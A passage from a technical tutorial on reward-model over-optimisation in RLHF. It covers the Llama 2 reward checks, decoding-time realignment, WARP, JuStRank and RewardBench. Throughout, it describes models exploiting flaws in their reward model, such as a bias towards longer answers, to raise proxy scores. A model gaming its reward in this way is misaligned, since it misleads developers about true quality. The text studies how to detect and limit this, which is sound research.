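The first two cases produce identical scores, although only one is an improvement. The last two also look the same, so a divergence would have shown that at least one scorer was wrong about the gain, but not which one. The general model could easily have been the wrong one, since there was less reason to expect it to be accurate on long conversations with Llama 2-Chat. The right response to a divergence would have been to have people compare the two versions rather than automatically reject the new one.

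Two scorers can agree more closely while their average becomes less accurate. If their errors each have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the error variance of their average is $(1+\rho)/2$. Their expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the two scores around their average, is $(1-\rho)/2$. With independent errors, both are 0.5. With a correlation of 0.8, the disagreement falls to 0.1 and the error variance of the average rises to 0.9.

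Meta's second reward model probably had quite a lot in common with the main ones. The main models also learned partly from open datasets, which the team kept because they did no visible harm and might make the models harder to exploit. Touvron and colleagues don't say which datasets the second model used or which base model it started from. The base model matters because reward models that share their pretraining are worse at exposing each other's errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues found.

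Length bias is the obvious candidate for an error shared by both reward models. Of the 1.5 million open comparisons that the team lists, 69% come from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Singhal and colleagues found that scores from a reward model trained on StackExchange data had a correlation of 0.55 with answer length. For WebGPT, another dataset on Meta's list, the correlation was 0.72. The average answer in Meta's own comparisons grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. The annotators were also writing harder prompts by then, so longer answers may have been justified. But if both reward models overrated length, longer answers would have raised both models' scores somewhat.

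Other surface features could have had the same effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models favoured structured answers in 89.5% of tests and verbose ones in 60.1%, and traces such biases to the training data. Across all the biases tested, the models' preferences differed from those of the human majority 39.4% of the time.

The check was still useful, because a similar test by Bai and colleagues had revealed over-optimisation. The scores from their two reward models, trained on halves of one dataset, eventually diverged, even though those models had far more in common than Meta's probably did. Bai and colleagues nonetheless called the test inconclusive because both models could fail in the same way. The agreement that the Llama 2 team saw is decent evidence that training had not gone far in exploiting quirks of Meta's reward models. It is much weaker evidence against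 a bias that both models could have learned, such as favouring longer responses.

### Whether renewing the reward model explains the agreement

Touvron and colleagues suggest that their repeated updates may have prevented a divergence. They did not train a version against an old reward model to test this, but later work did something similar on a small scale.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) extended the gold-model experiment to four rounds of preference training, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and a language model with 410 million. In each round, the researchers trained a new proxy on comparisons between the current language model's answers. After the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point (a KL divergence of about 200). By the fourth round, the gold score stayed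 positive even at high divergences, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed.

Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the language model from the SFT model each time was the most reliable option, because a model that had over-optimised in an early round was hard to correct later. Similarly, Meta trained its final helpfulness reward model on all of the company's helpfulness comparisons, and seems to have restarted from the base model for each new version.

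These results make the team's explanation plausible, but most of the gains from renewing the reward model had come by the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The experiment also had an advantage that Meta lacked, because its new labels came from the gold model and were correct by definition. If human annotators overrate long answers, a reward model trained on their new comparisons will too.

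Bai and colleagues trained two models on datasets of equal size, one of older comparisons and the other an even mix that included answers from more recent models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mix.

Another, simpler explanation for the agreement is that Meta may not have optimised hard enough for the scores to diverge. Picking the best of even 100 answers gives a KL divergence of at most 3.6, and the later PPO runs lasted only 200 to 400 steps, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

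### Human comparisons

As a last check on each new version, the team sampled from both it and its predecessor in the next annotation round. Annotators were going to compare answers anyway, so this compared the two versions on new prompts without extra annotation work. The check can catch errors that both reward models share, unless the annotators share them too. But like the human evaluation of InstructGPT, it covers only versions that were selected, so it can reveal a regression but not whether a rejected candidate was better. The paper gives no win rates from these comparisons.

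The final evaluation used more than 4,000 prompts, including single questions and longer conversations. Three annotators saw each pair of answers in random order and rated which was better on a seven-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The rival models were ChatGPT, Google's PaLM and three open models. Against ChatGPT, the largest Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%. Excluding ties, its win rate was 52.6%.

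Automated judges were more favourable. On the team's validation prompts, the latest version's win rate against ChatGPT was above 60% when judged by GPT-4, and higher still when judged by Meta's own reward models. The prompts were different, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the reward models' bias. It suggests that their scores overstated how well the model compared with ChatGPT, though they may still have ranked Meta's own versions correctly.

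The team lists several limits to the human evaluation. The prompts did not cover the full range of real use and included no coding or reasoning tasks, although an appendix gives an arithmetic problem as an example. Annotators judged only the last answer in a conversation, and their judgements were subjective. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and was lowest when the two models were closely matched.

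The result also depended on the system prompt. In the main comparison, ChatGPT had the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat, a set of standing instructions to be helpful, honest and safe. When the team removed it from ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%.

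## Decoding-time realignment and WARP: choosing a strength between two models

Developers have to set the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ before they know whether it will keep the model too close to the SFT model or let the model exploit the reward model's errors. Comparing several values requires a separate training run for each, which is expensive for large models. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can train once and then approximate the effect of other values of $\beta$ while generating text.

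### Deriving the mixture

For a given $\beta$, the model that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\beta(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The constant $Z_\beta(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the SFT model by a factor that grows with its reward, and grows more steeply when $\beta$ is small. Rearranging it gives the reward factor in terms of the two models:

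$$\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big) = Z_\beta(x)\,\frac{\pi_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Now suppose the developer wants the model that a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ would have produced. Its reward factor is $\exp(\lambda r/\beta)$, which is the old factor raised to the power $\lambda$. Substituting the ratio of the two models gives

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right]^{\lambda} = \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_\beta(y \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

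The term $Z_\beta(x)^\lambda$ drops out because it is the same for every answer to a prompt. $\lambda$ is an interpolation strength applied to probabilities instead of weights. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the SFT model and $\lambda = 1$ gives the trained one. If the developer trained with $\beta = 0.1$, then $\lambda = 0.5$ corresponds to a penalty of 0.2 and $\lambda = 2$ to a penalty of 0.05.

Nobody can compute this mixture exactly, because normalising it requires a sum over every possible answer. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the same formula to one token at a time. At each position a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Multiplying powers of probabilities amounts to adding multiples of logits, so the next token comes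 from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda h_\beta + (1-\lambda)h_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

where $h_\beta$ and $h_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ are the two models' logits. Here is an invented case with three possible tokens:

| Next token | SFT model ($\lambda = 0$) | $\lambda = 0.5$ | Trained model ($\lambda = 1$) | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55.4% | 50% | 35.1% |
| B | 39% | 42.4% | 45% | 43.8% |
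| C | 1% | 2.3% | 5% | 21.1% |

At $\lambda = 2$ the weight of token C is $0.05^2/0.01 = 0.25$. The weights of A and B are 0.417 and 0.519, so the probability of C is 0.25/1.186, or 21.1%. Training made C five times as likely, and doubling $\lambda$ applies that factor a second time. At $\lambda = 5$, the probability of C would be 97%. The rise from 1% to 5% may have been a side effect of training that did little harm, but a large $\lambda$ makes the model write C nearly every time. Liu and colleagues saw text break down in this way. When asked how to make a fake credit card, one chat model gave instructions at $\lambda = 0$, refused at $\lambda = 1$ and produced a garbled refusal at $\lambda = 10$.

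### Where the approximation fails, and what it costs

Mixing token by token ignores what comes later in the answer. Suppose both models start with token X or Y with equal probability. After X, they agree about the rest. After Y, there are two possible endings. The SFT model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the trained model gives them 10% and 90%. Token-by-token mixing leaves X and Y at 50% each for every $\lambda$, but in the exact mixture Y's share is 38% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 89% at $\lambda = 2$. The approximation is exact at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, and in this example it is much worse beyond 1 than between 0 and 1.

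The derivation also assumes that the trained model is the exact optimum for its $\beta$, which real training only approaches.

Generating each token requires running both models, so decoding takes twice the time and memory. A developer who is only choosing a strength can use mixtures to find a promising $\lambda$, then retrain at $\beta/\lambda$ and deploy that single model, so only the search requires running both models.

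### Whether retrained models behave as predicted

Liu and colleagues first tested the method with a reward they wrote themselves. They trained T5-small, a small text model, to summarise articles, with a reward of 0 for summaries between 40 and 50 units long and −1 for all others. At each strength, mixtures and retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar spreads of lengths. The reward rose with $\lambda$, but Google's PaLM 2, acting as a judge, preferred the summaries to the SFT model's less and less often, so choosing $\lambda$ by reward would have selected the worse summaries.

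A more realistic test was summarising Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on human preferences between summaries. The researchers trained a larger T5 model at $\beta = 0.1$ and tried six values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10, which correspond to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. They compared the strengths by PaLM 2's preferences on 1,000 test posts rather than by the training reward. Some mixtures with $\lambda$ above 1 beat the model trained at $\beta = 0.1$, which suggested that its penalty had been too strong. Retraining with weaker penalties confirmed this. When the researchers trained with DPO instead, the results from the mixtures suggested using a stronger penalty.

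Mixtures and retrained models agreed less well on a second measure, which was how often a model gave the human-preferred summary in a pair the higher average probability per token. They were close at small $\lambda$ but differed more as it grew. Mixing is therefore a good guide to which direction to adjust the strength, but a developer should retrain before trusting a strength far beyond 1.

The third task was to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding anything. The reward model had learned only to detect additions. At $\lambda = 2$ the example output stayed faithful and read naturally, but at $\lambda = 5$ the model copied the arguments word for word and then lapsed into fragments. Copying adds nothing, so this reward model gives it a good score.

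### Why the training reward cannot choose the strength

In these experiments a higher $\lambda$ brought a higher reward whether or not the answers improved, and for the exact mixture this always happens. Let $q(x,y)$ be any measure of an answer. Differentiating its average under the mixture gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\beta/\lambda}}[q] = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\beta/\lambda}}(q, r)$$

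where the covariance is over the mixture's answers to a prompt. If $q$ is the training reward itself, the covariance is a variance and can't be negative. The average reward then never falls as $\lambda$ rises, so a developer who picks $\lambda$ by that reward will always pick the largest value on the list.

Raising $\lambda$ improves true quality $q$ as long as better answers tend to get higher rewards among those the mixture currently writes. True quality stops rising at the $\lambda$ where that correlation disappears.

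### WARP: blending weights

A blend of weights is a single model, so it takes no extra compute to run. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) uses such blends at three stages of reinforcement learning.

In the first stage, the KL penalty measures distance from a running average of the model's own weights instead of from the SFT model. At every training step, this average moves 1% of the way towards the current weights, so the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point early on and lets it move further away later.

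The second stage merges two or more runs that began from the same model and saw the prompts in different orders. The researchers found that the changes made by different runs were nearly at right angles to each other. When two changes are equally long and at right angles, their plain average is only 71% as long as either one, which pulls the merged model back towards the start. They used spherical interpolation, which keeps the full length by multiplying each change by 0.71 instead of 0.5 before adding them. The merged model earned a higher reward than either run, at a slightly higher KL divergence.

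The third stage interpolates from the merged model back towards the starting one, with strength $\eta$ in the paper's notation ($\gamma$ in the earlier blending formula). A blend, usually at $\eta = 0.3$, then becomes the starting model for another round of all three stages.

Ramé and colleagues applied this to Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, and measured blends at $\eta$ = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. As $\eta$ fell, the KL divergence fell almost in proportion, but the reward fell more slowly. At any given divergence, a blend had a higher reward than the checkpoints saved during the training runs. By this measure, a developer who wants to stay near the SFT model does better with a blend than with an early checkpoint. Training for longer and then blending with a smaller $\eta$ also beat stopping sooner.

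If a model's logits changed linearly with its weights, interpolating the weights would give exactly the logit mixture that Liu and colleagues use, with $\lambda = \eta$. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that this approximation is reasonable, though not exact. Liu and colleagues tried both methods on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model trained with DPO, and found that interpolating the weights worked but scored lower than mixing the logits. A developer should recheck a strength chosen with one method before using it with the other.

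### Independent comparisons for WARP

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model reflects human preferences accurately only at low KL divergence. It was also the largest they had, so they had no larger one to use as a gold model. Instead, they compared their models' answers to held-out prompts with those of two Mistral models and Mixtral, a larger model from the same company. An answer gained 0.5 points for being slightly better, 1 for better and 1.5 for much better, and lost the same amounts for being worse. The researchers cite work on language models as judges for this method, so the preferences probably came from a model rather than people.

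| Model | Score against Mistral 7B v2 | Score against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1 (Google's release) | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with the running-average penalty | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The curve of reward against divergence improved in every round, though by less each time, while the preference scores stopped rising after the third. A developer who looked only at the curve would have run two more rounds with no gain in the judge's scores. Over-optimisation would explain this, but so would the model having reached the limit of its abilities.

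The third-round model also did better than Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six benchmarks reported. It scored 66.8% against 55.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its smallest gain was on the knowledge test MMLU, where it scored 57.6% against 56.4%. Google had trained the 1.1 release separately, so these gaps reflect more than the effect of blending. The side-by-side comparisons don't cover different values of $\eta$ within a round, so they support WARP as a whole but not the claim that people would prefer a blend at $\eta = 0.3$ to one at $\eta = 1$.

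Answer length is another reason to be cautious about the curves. Answers grew longer as divergence rose, and at the same divergence the third-round models produced longer answers than the first-round ones. If the reward model scores longer answers higher, some of the apparent improvement between rounds came from length. To address this, Ramé and colleagues tested a run that subtracted 0.0005 from the reward for each unit of length. Merging this run with an unpenalised one shortened the answers and also improved the curve.

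### Reading the whole curve

Both methods make it cheap to measure many strengths, so a developer can look at the whole curve of scores before choosing. Zephyr-7B shows why this helps. Liu and colleagues mixed its SFT and trained versions at eleven strengths from 0 to 2, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions. The score was close to its highest at $\lambda = 1$ but almost as high at 0.5. They then retrained the model at the matching penalty of 0.2:

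| | SFT model | Retrained, $\beta = 0.2$ | Original, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | – | 7.23 | 7.37 |
| GSM8K | 36.5% | 30.0% | 12.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 54.7% | 57.5% |

The original model had lost nearly two thirds of the SFT model's accuracy in mathematics. It scored 0.14 points higher on MT-Bench than the more cautious version, but that difference could easily be noise. If the two models' grades differ by about 2 points on a typical question, the standard error over 160 questions is 0.16. The original model also did a little better on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. Choosing the model with the highest MT-Bench score would have meant accepting a large loss in mathematics that MT-Bench did not measure.

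Neither paper gives a rule for how modest the strength should be. One simple rule is to take the smallest strength that achieves 90% of the highest gain in proxy score. The table shows the results of this rule for the invented curves from the earlier example of searching over strengths, where true quality is $2s - 2s^2$ and the reward model's error is $cs$.

| Error slope $c$ | Strength with the highest score | True gain | Strength with 90% of that score | True gain |
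|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −0.63 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The rule gives up a tenth of the available gain if the reward model is flawless, but it turns a loss, or no gain, into a real improvement if the reward model is badly flawed. The score is nearly flat around its peak, so reducing the strength by a third lowers the proxy score only slightly, while avoiding the range where most of the damage happens.

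For exact mixtures, the reward gained per unit of extra KL divergence is $\beta/\lambda$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.2 at $\lambda = 0.5$, 0.1 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.05 at $\lambda = 2$. The curve of reward against KL divergence flattens at the same rate whether the reward model is excellent or useless, so a bend is not in itself a sign of over-optimisation. The curve's shape can show where further reward requires much more KL divergence, but not where true quality peaks.

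### Why the reward model must be sound near the start

A modest strength protects against errors that grow with distance but does little about errors in the SFT model's ordinary answers, as we saw with Wahi's scorer B. At $\lambda = 0$, the covariance in the formula is taken over the SFT model's own answers. If it is positive, a small step improves quality. If it is negative, quality falls from the first step, and a small $\lambda$ only limits the harm.

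Such errors can come from the preference data. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), a paper on averaging the weights of several reward models, describes two main difficulties that lead to reward models being exploited. First, the answers change during training, though staying near the SFT model reduces this problem. Second, human preferences are inconsistent, which can distort the scores of ordinary answers too.

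A developer can test for this before any preference training by sampling several answers per prompt from the SFT model, having people judge which are better, and checking whether the reward model ranks each prompt's answers the same way. If it does, that justifies a small strength. Repeating the test on answers from a stronger mixture would show whether a larger strength is safe.

### Image models and small stand-ins

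*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) extended decoding-time realignment to diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Each step draws from a normal distribution, and mixing two normal distributions the way Liu and colleagues mix token distributions gives another normal distribution. When both models use the same variance, the mixture's mean is $(1-\lambda)\mu_{\mathrm{ref}} + \lambda\mu_{\mathrm{trained}}$.

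The researchers trained the image model SDXL at six penalty weights from 500 to 10,000, at about 336 GPU-hours each, and tested how well mixtures based on one of these models reproduced the others. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the average error on PickScore, a reward model for images, was 0.15% of the mean score. That error matters because the models trained at penalties from 1,000 to 10,000 differed from one another by only about 0.3%. Starting from the model trained at 2,000, the mixture that imitated a penalty of 1,000 ($\lambda = 2$) ranked fifth of the six, whereas the model trained at 1,000 ranked first by a small margin. The method is more useful for correcting a bad model. The one trained at 500 had over-optimised its reward, and mixing it with the original at $\lambda = 0.25$ produced images much like those of the model trained at 2,000.

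Another way to make the search faster is to run it on a smaller model. In *αTransfer*, Huang, Tam and colleagues (2026) merged models fine-tuned for different tasks, searched for the best strengths on a small model and applied them to a larger one of the same family. Across many combinations of strengths, the accuracies of the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open language model, had a rank correlation of 0.90. With the simplest merging method, the transferred strengths gave the 4-billion-parameter model the same accuracy as a direct search (76.03%) in an eleventh of the time. The 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 1.8 percentage points, and one pair of vision models lost 7. A short follow-up search on the large model recovered most of the loss in most of the cases where the researchers tried it.

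Huang and colleagues chose strengths by accuracy on tasks with known answers, not by reward score, and did not test whether the best strength of preference training carries over in the same way. It may not, because Raychev and colleagues trained models of different sizes with thinking judges, and the models peaked at very different points.

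## JuStRank: whether reward models rank whole models correctly

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it picks the better of two answers. But choosing between versions of a model requires ranking whole models correctly. A reward model can judge most pairs of answers correctly and still misrank two models if its errors mostly favour the same one.

Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 prompts, and people prefer A's answer on 600 of them and B's on 400. Two invented scorers judge the same answers:

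| | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 65% |
| Errors on prompts where people prefer A | 200 | 210 |
| Errors on prompts where people prefer B | 0 | 140 |
| Prompts won by A | 400 | 530 |
| Prompts won by B | 600 | 470 |

Scorer 1 makes fewer errors but ranks the models wrongly, because every error favours B. This could happen if B wrote longer answers and the scorer had a length bias. Scorer 2 errs at the same rate whether A's or B's answer is better, so A still ranks first, though it wins on 53% of the prompts instead of 60%.

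In general, if a scorer has the same accuracy $p$ whichever model wrote the better answer, it turns a true win rate $w$ into

$$w' = 0.5 + (2p-1)(w-0.5)$$

With $p = 0.65$, a measured lead is only 30% of its true size, so detecting it takes about 11 times as many prompts as with a perfect scorer. More prompts therefore make up for scorer 2's errors but not scorer 1's.

Real scorers show the same pattern. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, which includes 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on answers by 20 models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as a judge, agreed with 62.6% of the votes and misordered 14 of the 190 pairs of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a different judging prompt, agreed with 65.3% of the votes but misordered 27 pairs.

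*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that a judge treating every model alike is enough to identify the right ranking when answers have only two grades, but not when they have three or more. Suppose answers deserve 0, 1 or 2 points, and a judge gives them 0, 0.2 and 2 respectively, whichever model wrote them. A model whose answers always deserve 1 point averages 0.2 from this judge. A model whose answers deserve 2 points on 40% of prompts and 0 on the rest should rank lower, with a true average of 0.8, but the judge also gives it 0.8 and so ranks it higher. Reward-model scores can take any value, so they are open to this problem.

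### How well the reward models ranked 63 models

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) directly tested how well judges rank whole models. They collected answers from 63 chat models to the same 500 difficult prompts and had 48 judges score them. Eight of the judges were reward models. The other 40 came from prompting ten ordinary language models in four ways: for a score out of 100, for one of five verbal grades, for a yes or no on whether the answer was good, and for a comparison with an answer by GPT-4.

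JuStRank used a human ranking of 59 of the 63 models as its reference, based on about 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes on difficult English prompts. It measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and 0.82 means that about 91% of pairs are in the same order.

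The table shows the reward models' results for rankings based on each model's mean score and on its share of wins against the others. The last two columns measure judge behaviour and are explained below.

| Reward model | $\tau$, mean score | $\tau$, share of wins | Decisiveness | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.816 | 1.84 | 0.085 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.800 | 0.762 | 1.84 | 0.092 |
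| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.786 | 0.780 | 2.46 | 0.100 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 0.757 | 0.765 | 1.39 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.731 | 0.717 | 2.35 | 0.113 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.728 | 0.716 | 1.90 | 0.098 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.716 | 0.712 | 2.30 | 0.114 |
| Eurus-7B | 0.641 | 0.629 | 2.49 | 0.138 |

The best judge was a 72-billion-parameter language model, with a $\tau$ of 0.827. The best reward model, with 8 billion parameters, nearly matched it, and the worst reward model still ordered 82% of pairs correctly.

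The mean score also gave a better ranking than the share of wins for seven of the eight reward models, though usually only slightly. A few large margins can distort a mean, as in the toy case with versions A, B and C, but they evidently had little effect on the rankings across 500 prompts and models of widely differing quality.

When Gera and colleagues compared their results with RewardBench, a popular test of accuracy on pairs of answers, the more accurate judges were not always better at ranking models. Part of the mismatch may have arisen because the language-model judges had slightly different prompts in the two tests, and because some developers may have tuned their reward models to do well on RewardBench.

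### Decisiveness and bias towards particular models

Many judges exaggerated the gaps between models. When people preferred the stronger of two models about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B as a judge tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call this decisiveness and measure it by fitting a curve that converts human win rates into the judge's. A value of 1 means no exaggeration, and a value of 2 turns a human win rate of 60% into 65% and one of 80% into 90%. All eight reward models had values above 1.

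Judges may exaggerate the gaps between models relative to humans because Arena voters have different tastes, which pulls human win rates towards 50%, or because judges rely on surface signs of a strong model. Either way, exaggerating a gap leaves the order unchanged and makes the better model easier to spot with few prompts. More decisive judges tended to rank models better (a correlation of 0.55 with $\tau$). But a developer who uses a decisive scorer's win rate to measure an improvement will overestimate its size.

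Bias does more harm, and judges with more of it ranked models worse (a correlation of −0.56). For each model, JuStRank averages the difference between the judge's win rates and human win rates over all opponents, after allowing for decisiveness. The bias in the table is the standard deviation of these averages across models. A value of 0.085 means the judge typically overrates or underrates a model by 8.5 percentage points of win rate.

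Most judges shared some of these biases. They strongly overrated Athene-70B, an open chat model, and often ranked it first. They underrated an early version of GPT-4, which humans ranked 27th but which had a median rank of 38 among the judges. A developer who checked one of these judges against another would probably have found that both made the same mistakes.

### A newer test on the same answers people saw

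In JuStRank, the judges and the Arena voters saw different prompts and answers, although the prompts were of a similar kind. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, removed this difference by giving judges 4,000 Arena comparisons of nine chat models on which people had already voted. The five judges were recent language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none was a dedicated reward model.

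Rankings depended heavily on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached a $\tau$ of 0.89, two larger Claude models reached 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna reached only 0.17. Nine models form only 36 pairs, so these values correspond to 2, 6 and 15 pairs in the wrong order. The two best judges agreed only weakly with individual votes (a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 and 0.30, where 0 is chance), which fits with scattered errors having little effect on a ranking.

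The two best judges also needed few prompts. On 23 pairs of models where voters clearly preferred one, each judge reliably picked the voters' choice from 25 comparisons on all but one pair. On eight of the pairs, it took 50 or more human votes to identify that choice reliably.

Han and Kim also tested whether adding a second judge from another company makes a conclusion more reliable. Haiku and Flash-Lite each judged 22 of 23 pairs correctly and shared their one error, so requiring them to agree removed no errors. GPT-6 Luna reached a statistically significant verdict on 14 pairs, and 7 of those verdicts were correct. Requiring Haiku to agree removed six of Luna's seven errors but left a verdict on only 8 of the 23 pairs. A second judge is therefore useful mainly when the first is poor, and a developer can't easily tell whether the first is poor without human votes.

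### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts results

Accuracy remains the main measure of reward models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives the practical reason that measuring accuracy requires only preference labels, not the true reward. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first benchmark of this kind, with 2,985 pairs of answers in four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). A reward model's score is its accuracy averaged over the categories.

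Frick and colleagues tested whether such scores predict the results of training. They had nine reward models that did well on RewardBench score the same 128,000 answers, 16 to each of 8,000 prompts, all written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each prompt, the reward model's highest-scoring answer became the preferred answer and a randomly chosen one became the rejected answer. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's resulting pairs and entered all nine copies in Chatbot Arena, where they collected 12,190 votes on these and three unmodified models.

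The copies scored between 1172 and 1216, while Llama without the extra training scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest at 340 billion parameters, therefore produced no measurable improvement. Among these strong reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results.

Accuracy on the Arena votes predicted the results best. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers gave most weight to the categories where a reward model did worst, possibly because training exploits any weak spot in the reward model. But they had only nine reward models, so the 95% interval for that correlation is roughly 0.3 to 0.96. They also compared many combinations of metric and category, so selection bias probably inflates the highest correlation.

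How well a reward model ranked the 20 Arena models had almost no correlation with the result of training with it. Frick and colleagues suggest that rankings are too coarse a measure. Another possible explanation is that each reward model only compared answers from one model during training, so a bias towards some models over others could do no damage. By the same reasoning, a reward model that works well in training may still be a poor choice for comparing models.

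*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. On most prompts the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The researchers then tested the benchmark's predictions in two ways.

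First, 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers by one SFT model, on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The reward models' average results across the benchmarks had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

Second, they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO, starting from the same SFT model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Here the benchmark helped only to rule out poor reward models. Those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on it led to similar results, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data. Some reward models with top scores did much worse because they came from a different base model or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the model itself.

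That advice applies to training, whereas for checking a finished model, Eisenstein and colleagues' results favour a reward model with a different base from that of the reward model used in training. Someone choosing from a leaderboard could easily pick two with the same base by accident. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, found that about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 came from the Llama 3 family.

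A high benchmark rank is thus good evidence that a reward model can pick the best of several answers by one model. It is much weaker evidence that the reward model can compare versions of a model, although Zheng and colleagues cite a RewardBench rank to support the one they used to choose extrapolation strengths. The rank also depends on the benchmark. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that, among 21 language models tested as judges, some moved by up to 14 places from one benchmark to another. A developer can use a benchmark to rule out weak scorers, but should test the remaining ones on versions that people have already compared.

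### Distribution shift

A benchmark also measures accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but preference training keeps changing the answers a model writes. A reward model trained on the SFT model's answers therefore becomes less reliable as preference training continues, a problem called distribution shift.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the SFT model's answers would not solve the problem. A reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the answers in the data. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to one stretch of a curve, more points from that stretch fix the line more precisely but do not make it follow the curve elsewhere.

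Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that the current model is more likely to produce. If $\pi$ is the current model, a comparison between a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)\,\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

If the current model is three times as likely as the SFT model to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The method needs no new labels or answers. Ackermann and colleagues trained the language model until it stopped improving, retrained the reward model with the new comparison weights, and repeated the cycle.

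They tested this with a gold reward model that compared each answer with a reference answer. For a 1-billion-parameter model writing summaries, the win rate was 62.9% with ordinary PPO and 73.6% after two rounds of retraining. For a 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot, it rose from 66.1% to 69.5%.

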